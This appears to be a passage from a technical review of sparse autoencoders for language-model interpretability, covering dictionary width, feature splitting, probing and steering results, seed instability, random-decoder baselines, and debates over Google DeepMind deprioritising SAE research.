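Here $n$ is the dictionary width and $k$ is the number of active latents. The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens, and it shrinks faster when more latents are active. The second term is a floor that widening cannot remove. If the first term is 0.10, the floor is 0.05 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, quadrupling the width multiplies the first term by $4^{-0.2}$, or 0.76, and the total error falls from 0.150 to 0.126.

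*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) also models reconstruction, using dictionary width and the diversity of the training activations. Such formulas predict how much error the extra latents remove, but not whether those latents help with a task.

### A concept split four ways

Suppose a narrow SAE has one latent that fires on all computer code and on nothing else. A wider SAE replaces it with four latents, for Python, C, HTML and Java, each covering a quarter of the code. The table shows the effect of using only some of the four latents, either to detect code in a balanced set of texts or to remove it by setting those latents to zero.

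| Latents used | Code texts covered | Probe accuracy | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 62.5% | 0.625 |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 75% | 87.5% | 0.875 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

A probe that uses only the wide SAE's Python latent correctly classifies a quarter of the code texts and all the texts without code. The narrow SAE's single code latent would have got every text right. Similarly, setting the Python latent to zero has no effect on the other three quarters of the code.

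A wider dictionary affects steering differently, because adding a latent's direction works on any text, whether or not the latent was active. Steering with the Python latent would make the model write Python, which suits someone who wanted Python but not someone who wanted code in general.

If the dictionary were made four times wider twice more, and every latent split into four again each time, the concept would occupy 16 latents and then 64. Someone who can edit only 20 latents could cover all 16, but only 20 of the 64 (31%).

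### Probing with up to a million latents

Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on all the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, including some with 1 million latents. Averaged over datasets, L0 values and the number of latents in the probe, narrower SAEs did slightly better, but width had almost no effect. Raising L0 or giving the probe more latents helped more.

They also varied the number of latents in the probe from 1 to 512, using an SAE with 131,000 latents. As the probe grew, the AUC rose on almost every dataset, usually gradually. We would expect this if concepts are spread over several latents, but a larger probe can also score higher by adding up signals only loosely related to the concept.

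Width also made little difference in Chanin's tests on the same datasets, where the two Gemma-2-2B SAEs, with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, scored about equally well.

Splitting alone should make probes with one latent clearly worse as SAEs get wider, but less hedging may offset some of the harm. Wide SAEs can also still have fairly general latents. For example, an SAE with 1 million latents had one for ungrammatical text, which helped Kantamneni and colleagues find labelling errors and had an AUC of 0.76 on the original labels.

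Many of the datasets test common concepts, such as sentiment, sports and programming languages, which an SAE with 16,000 latents may already represent. A wider dictionary could help more with rare concepts, but an average over these datasets would barely show the gain.

### Removing concepts from wider dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents for each of the seven SAEBench designs. They also tested Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, which had 16,000 to 1 million latents, at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The table shows how scores changed as width increased.

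| Metric | Seven designs, 4,000 to 65,000 latents | Gemma Scope, 16,000 to 1 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Better |
| Absorption | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka | Worse |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Worse for most, generally better for Matryoshka | Worse |

Targeted probe perturbation also got worse with width in Gemma Scope, while unlearning depended more on the layer.

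Karvonen and colleagues suggest that splitting explains why most designs got worse at isolating concepts, and that Matryoshka SAEs avoid this because they keep general latents alongside the narrow ones.

ReLU SAEs don't fit this explanation well. According to the paper's main text, Matryoshka is the only design that improves, but according to a figure caption, ReLU SAEs also improved on SCR between 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Their absorption got worse with width, so more absorption does not always mean a lower SCR score. ReLU SAEs also had the lowest SCR scores of all the designs, which left them more room to improve.

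Chanin found problems with SCR, so the evidence on absorption is more convincing, although it comes only from tests of words' first letters.

### Whether the number of edited latents explains the decline

The main SCR results come from setting 20 latents to zero at every width. That is about 0.5% of a 4,096-latent dictionary but 0.03% of a 65,536-latent one. The wider SAE might therefore score lower simply because the edit changes a smaller share of its latents.

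To test this, Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison between dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents, setting 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents to zero. They report that SCR still declined in designs without nested groups, apart from the ReLU exception in the caption. If SCR declined only because 20 latents were too few, the decline should disappear once the edit includes all the relevant latents at both widths.

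This makes the objection less likely to be correct but does not rule it out. The researchers changed the same number of latents at both widths. To change an equal share of each dictionary, they would need to compare, for example, 20 latents in the narrower SAE with 80 in the wider one. The largest edits are also the least informative, because differences between designs were consistent from 5 to 50 latents but not at 500.

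The objection makes little practical difference to someone who inspects latents by hand. If a wider SAE needs four times as many edits to remove a concept, they have four times as many latents to find and check.

### Equal data and unequal compute

Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE in the suite on the same 500 million tokens. Training compute grows in proportion to width, so the widest SAEs used about 16 times as much as the narrowest. At equal compute, the widest would have trained on a sixteenth as much data as the narrowest.

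A wide SAE can still be at a disadvantage when trained on the same amount of data as a narrower one, because each latent has fewer examples to learn from. At an L0 of 80, an average latent fires about 9.8 million times during training in an SAE with 4,096 latents, but only about 610,000 times in one with 65,536. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, found that the best number of latents and of training steps both increased with the compute budget. The researchers judged this by training loss, which they acknowledged was an imperfect measure.

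Too little training is unlikely to explain the whole decline, since the Gemma Scope SAEs show the same pattern after much longer training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma Scope SAEs for comparison that were trained on 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as the SAEBench suite.

### A design that improves with width

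Vafaii and colleagues tested dictionaries with 16,000 to 524,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They measured probing performance and used RAVEL to measure how well single attributes could be edited. Scores for existing SAEs largely levelled off as width increased, while scores for their own design, BeFOND, kept improving. This is some evidence that extra width doesn't help existing SAEs with editing, even if it doesn't always harm them.

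The researchers argue that ordinary SAEs have trouble telling overlapping latents apart. Activations at this layer have 2,304 entries, so a dictionary with 524,000 latents has about 227 directions for every entry, compared with 7 for one with 16,000. An ordinary encoder calculates each latent's value in one pass. BeFOND has no encoder and instead updates its latents repeatedly, so that each one takes account of what the others already explain. In simplified form, the evidence for latent $i$ is

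$$e_i = \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \left(\mathbf{x} - \sum_{j \neq i} r_j \mathbf{d}_j\right)$$

where $r_j$ is the current estimate of the probability that latent $j$ is active. Suppose two directions of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the activation equals the first direction. At the start, with both probabilities near zero, the evidence is 1 for the first latent and 0.6 for the second. Once the first latent's probability reaches 1, the evidence for the second falls to zero. An ordinary encoder could use a threshold to remove the false 0.6, but it would then also miss real activations of that strength.

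BeFOND also rescales training updates so that rare and common latents learn at the same local rate. In ordinary training, a latent that rarely fires gets few useful updates, and latents fire less often on average as the dictionary widens at a fixed L0. A BeFOND dictionary with 524,000 latents matched the Gemma Scope SAEs on probing after about 6 million training tokens.

These results suggest that the plateau comes partly from how ordinary SAEs read and learn their latents, and that width itself may be less of a problem. However, the team that designed BeFOND produced these results, and they cover only one layer of one model.

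### Steering with wider dictionaries

The main steering studies on language models provide little evidence about the effect of width. Xu Wang and colleagues gave all 90 of their SAEs about 16,000 latents, while Jørgensen and Hansen mainly used SAEs with 131,000. The two studies used different concepts and selection methods, so comparing their scores doesn't show what width contributed.

In an image-classification test by Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, accuracy stayed between 64.1% and 64.6% as SAE width varied fourfold, from 3,072 to 12,288 latents. Their method strengthens all the active latents at once, which is equivalent to

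$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}) + \alpha(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x})$$

before the result is rescaled to its original length. Here $\mathbf{b}$ is roughly the average activation and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The edit depends on the SAE's whole reconstruction, so it makes no difference whether one latent or four supply a given part of it. The result therefore says little about steering with a single latent, where splitting matters more.

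The lower reconstruction error of a wide SAE also does not guarantee better steering. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compares steering directions from 15 sparse dictionaries trained on an astronomy model. All 15 worked better than a random direction of the same length, but reconstruction error did not predict which would steer best.

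## Whether the shortfall can be trained away

Even with newer designs and wider dictionaries, SAEs still trail supervised methods on most tasks. Some researchers argue that no way of training an SAE could close the gap, while others point to faults that better training has already reduced. Better training could help, because current SAEs often miss features that a sparse dictionary could represent. But even a perfect dictionary might do worse than a probe trained on labels.

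### What latents can add to a probe

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot hold information about a label that the activation lacks. In the notation of information theory,

$$I(y; \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})) \le I(y; \mathbf{x})$$

where $y$ is the label and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With unlimited examples and a flexible enough classifier, a probe on the activation does at least as well as any probe on the latents.

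An SAE probe could still perform better when examples are limited, because it is chosen from a smaller set of classifiers, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no average gain in their tests.

More data does not always make this kind of bias irrelevant. Smith and colleagues distinguish three things a probe can learn: noise, which predicts the label only in the training examples; spurious correlations, which predict it wherever the data come from the same source; and the true signal, which also predicts it elsewhere. More examples from the same source remove noise but not spurious correlations. In their harmful-intent test, both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on familiar prompts, so noise was not the problem. The SAE probes seem to have relied more on spurious correlations than the other probes did.

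A commenter on their post made the stronger claim that an SAE probe can learn only a subset of the functions that a linear probe can, because latents are basically linear in the activation. This is wrong because the encoder is not linear. Suppose one entry $t$ of the activation is −1 for cold weather, 0 for mild and 1 for hot, and the label is "extreme weather". A linear probe on $t$ ranks one extreme above mild weather and the other below it, so its AUC is 0.5 if the extremes are equally common. An SAE can have one latent for $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ and another for $\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$. A probe that adds them gets $|t|$, which has an AUC of 1.

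A linear probe on the raw activation can use the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so neither it nor a probe on the SAE's latents can learn everything the other can. However, Kantamneni and colleagues' baselines included small neural networks and boosted trees, which can learn a nonlinear function like $|t|$ from the raw activation.

### Labels that training never uses

An SAE learns its latents before anyone chooses a label, so a probe that uses a single latent has to use a direction that already exists. A linear probe learns a new direction for each label.

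The same commenter pointed out that this could hurt even an SAE that had found the model's own concepts. The model might represent "schmarmful intent", which correlates 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. Unlike a single latent, a dense probe can adjust for the difference. The commenter argued that interpretability researchers should care more about the model's version of the concept, and suggested testing whether SAEs help predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

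AlignSAE adds concept labels to the loss, but researchers can also train an SAE for a broad use, such as steering, without them. Kantamneni and Engels mention that Goodfire, an interpretability company, has to some extent prioritised steering performance in its SAEs. This seems more promising for steering than for probing, because researchers can see a direction's effect in the model's output, but they need labels to know exactly how a person has defined a concept.

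### Different dictionaries from the same data

If activations had one correct decomposition and training reliably found it, two SAEs trained on the same data would learn the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed. They paired the latents one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

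The SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. In a set of nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight. Overlap fell as dictionaries became wider or used more active latents, and rose with longer training. ReLU and Gated SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, so the older designs did better on this measure.

Latents that appeared in only one SAE were harder to describe on average, but some had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE fired on unrelated text. Someone looking for a particular latent may therefore find it with one seed and miss it with another. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

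Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined what happens to the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that had a similar decoder direction:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j^{(s)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

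The overlap averaged about 0.75, and most latents reappeared in either nearly all the SAEs or almost none. It may be higher than in Pythia partly because these SAEs were narrower and the test ignored encoder directions.

Removing stable latents, which reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable latents, which reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents also tended to represent simpler patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

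Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across seeds, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked about as well on another. The SAEs seem to divide the same region differently. The region's effective dimension was still 59–65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable latents.

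The team also built an SAE that depends less on the random seed. They pooled latents from SAEs trained with many seeds, kept those most likely to reappear, and trained the result briefly. The new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and was competitive with a TopK SAE on SAEBench. But the team claims no clear improvement on tasks, so dependence on the seed is probably not the main cause of the shortfall.

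### Concepts with several dimensions or many parts

A dictionary can vary from seed to seed because a concept has more than one dimension. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle. Four latents, each a quarter turn from the next, can rebuild every day exactly with at most two active. They can still do this if all four are rotated around the circle by the same angle, whatever that angle is.

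The table shows how strongly one latent fires on four of the days, first when it points midway between Saturday and Sunday, and then after the whole set has turned by 45 degrees.

| Direction of the latent | Friday | Saturday | Sunday | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the weekend | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | 0 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

With the original set, this latent alone can detect the weekend. After the turn, it fires more strongly on Monday than on Saturday, so a one-latent probe fails, and steering with the latent would push the model towards a point between Sunday and Monday. A dense probe works in both cases because it learns its own direction. A two-latent probe also works after the turn, because the neighbouring latent fires strongly on Friday and Saturday, and the sum is highest on the weekend.

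Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in artificial activations whose true features lay in a low-dimensional region. Their SAEs recovered the region, but the individual latents did not match the true features.

A different problem arises if a concept depends on many features. Suppose a label is positive whenever the sum of 100 independent, equally important features is above average, and a perfect SAE has one latent for each feature. A probe that can use only 20 latents will be right about 65% of the time, while a dense probe can add up all 100 features. More training cannot help, because every latent is already correct. The probe would have to use more latents, which would make it harder to interpret.

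It is unclear how many of the concepts people want to detect have this structure. This question doesn't arise in tests with known one-dimensional features, but SAEs have trouble in those tests too.

### Missing features in a synthetic test

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a test with 3,200 true features, which are random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation is a weighted sum of about 20 of them. The researchers gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

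When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were far more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

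The TopK result shows that these features can be learned, at least when they are equally common, so the other designs failed because of how they were trained. The researchers think TopK did better because its hard limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions. The test also shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance with the wrong directions.

The team argues that real activations would be harder because their features are correlated. But the artificial activations are much harder in one respect, because about 20 features are active at once in only 100 dimensions. Suppose every active feature has a strength of 1 and an encoder reads each feature along its true direction. Interference from the active features would give the inactive ones readings with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100} = 0.45$. About 40 inactive features would then have readings above 1, compared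 with about 10 of the 20 active ones.

For Gemma-2-2B, with 160 of 73,728 features active in 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives only about 5 false readings and 80 correct ones. The comparison is rough because real features are not random directions of equal strength, but it suggests that the 7–9% figure should not be taken as an estimate of the share of features SAEs recover in language models.

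### Partly random dictionaries

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so the team compared trained SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed random. If a high score shows that an SAE has learned the model's features, these versions should do much worse. There were three:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder keeps its random directions, while the encoder learns as usual.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder keeps its random directions, while the thresholds and decoder learn.
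- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. The researchers drew the frozen decoder's directions at random, with the same covariance as real activations.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
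|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE's latents were also almost as easy to describe as the trained SAE's, with an automated interpretability score of 0.88 compared with 0.90.

Across all the models and layers tested, trained SAEs were significantly better than the random versions in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 RAVEL comparisons. The paper nevertheless concludes that the random versions match trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. Those two scores come from different random versions, the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for RAVEL, and no single version matched the trained SAE on both.

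The frozen decoder is also a weak control for probing, because a probe uses only the encoder, which was still trained. With the frozen encoder, a more relevant control, a one-latent probe beat guessing by 13.8 percentage points, compared with 22.1 for the trained SAE. Random encoder directions gave over 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a label by chance, and the labelled examples allow the probe to find them.

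The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the random starting direction and $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction of length one at right angles to it. Training can choose $\mathbf{u}$ freely, so a latent can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any feature. The researchers calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the allowed distance of any starting direction is practically zero. That rules out a close match but not a useful partial one.

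The results with tighter limits are stronger evidence: when the similarity had to stay above 0.95, which leaves room for a learned part of at most 0.31, the RAVEL score was still 0.681. Good RAVEL scores therefore do not require directions close to the model's features, because the mask that RAVEL trains on labelled examples can combine many imprecise latents.

Results from the other two settings, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, provide little evidence about editing. Fully trained SAEs had RAVEL scores of only 0.51 to 0.53 there, and an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it gets 0 for changing the intended attribute and about 1 for leaving the others alone.

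The researchers present their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. The findings also suggest a weakness in training. In one JumpReLU SAE, variance explained reached 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final value of 0.86, while most decoder directions were still near their random starting points. SAEs may achieve good reconstruction before they learn good directions, and training may then put little pressure on the directions to change. TopK's success on artificial features did not carry over to Gemma, where its partly random versions were also competitive with the fully trained version.

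### What the reconstruction error contains

The part of an activation that an SAE misses could be noise or something that a better SAE would capture. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that much of it is predictable. A linear function of the activation accounts for a large share of the error:

$$\mathbf{e} \approx A\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$$

Shrinkage is a simple example of what can produce such an error. If an SAE's output were always 90% of the correct activation, the error would be exactly $0.1\mathbf{x}$. The size of the error on each token is also predictable from either the activation or the errors of smaller SAEs, so a large SAE tends to reconstruct badly the same tokens that a small one does.

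The paper divides the variance left unexplained by SAEs from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B into features absent from the dictionary, other error that is linear in the activation, and nonlinear error. Adding latents can supply the absent features, but reducing the other two kinds of error may require a different way of encoding or training. The paper reports that using SAEs trained on earlier parts of the model reduces, but does not eliminate, both the nonlinear error and the total error.

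Reducing the reconstruction error would help probing only where the missing part of the activation contains information about the concept, as seems to have been the case in Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test. It would make less difference to steering.

### Dictionaries built from labels

Researchers who already know which features matter can build a sparse dictionary directly and see how well it works. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) did this for GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

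Earlier work had shown which attention heads the model uses for this task. It had also identified three relevant attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For each value of each attribute, the researchers calculated a direction from labelled sentences. The one for "Mary" as the correct answer is

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]$$

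They then rebuilt each activation from the overall average and three of these directions, one per attribute. To change the answer from Mary to Mike, one can subtract the direction for Mary and add the one for Mike.

To test the dictionary, the researchers replaced the activations with these reconstructions and measured the difference in log probability between the correct name and the repeated one. They divided this by the original difference, which averaged about 3.3. If the difference fell to 3.0, the score would be 0.91. They also removed the reconstruction, keeping only the average and the error, to check that the model stopped favoring the correct name. The dictionary passed both tests and allowed precise edits.

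A sparse dictionary can therefore work well on this task when its features are known, so any shortfall of an SAE here comes from learning the features. Makelov and colleagues report that newer designs, such as Gated and TopK, were competitive with the supervised dictionary. For edits, this result applies to SAEs trained on the task's own sentences. SAEs trained on general text also had interpretable latents for the task. The researchers observed that SAEs tend to favor features with large magnitudes and to split one concept among too many latents, either of which could explain failures.

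The task suits sparse dictionaries unusually well because it has three known attributes that are either present or absent, while harmful intent has no such set of known attributes. Still, the result fits other evidence that part of the gap comes from training. Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduced absorption by changing the loss, and finetuning on chats closed about half the gap in harmful-intent probing. Choosing latents by their effect on the output improved steering without new training, so some of the shortfall there came from how people used the SAEs.

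### Google DeepMind's explanations and Marks's reply

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that they would deprioritise fundamental SAE research "for the moment". They gave four possible reasons why sparse probes had failed to detect harmful intent reliably on unfamiliar prompts. The table shows what each reason would mean for SAEs.

| Possible reason | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect SAE | SAEs have a fundamental problem, or the label is vague |
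| The SAE represents the relevant concepts, but not cleanly | Better training could help |
| The SAE has no latents for some of the relevant concepts | Better training could help |
| Latents for misleading patterns are as clear as those for the real concept | Removing the misleading latents could help |

They guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. They doubted that a vague label was the whole explanation, because linear probes generalised well. They had also removed some misleading patterns from the data, which should have helped about as much as removing the latents for those patterns.

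The team said the probing result alone would not have changed its plans. It also considered other groups' negative results on probing, unlearning and steering. In one, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes. The team no longer expected SAEs to be a "game-changer" and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. But it expected them to remain useful for exploring unexplained model behaviour, and called Matryoshka SAEs an optimistic sign. It said it might return to the research if someone made significant progress on the main problems. Google DeepMind released more SAEs that December, in Gemma Scope 2.

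Sam Marks, who helped develop the SHIFT method for removing unwanted concepts, disagreed with the team's reading of the probing result. He wrote that sparse probing does not test whether an SAE has found a complete and clear decomposition, because even with a perfect SAE, sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. If they do not, he argued, that counts against the usefulness of interpretability more broadly.

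Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Google DeepMind post, replied that if the justification for SAEs is practical, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been satisfied with a score slightly below the linear probe's. He thought a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor. He thought most of the promising uses of SAEs were in discovery and in generating hypotheses.

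Marks is right that a perfect dictionary could lose on this test, as the example with 100 features shows. But tests with known features do measure the decomposition, and current SAEs have also done poorly on several of those. His argument therefore weakens the conclusion people can draw from probing, but it doesn't show that the SAEs were good.

Marks proposed a different test, in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones a classifier may use, as in SHIFT. In the task involving professions and gender, the person can recognise the gender latents, whereas a supervised probe for gender would need data that separate gender from profession.

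Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also works well on that task, which makes SHIFT's success less impressive. He still thought the approach could matter where no one can collect the right labels, for example to distinguish a model that gives the answer it represents as true from one that gives the answer it predicts people will believe. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.
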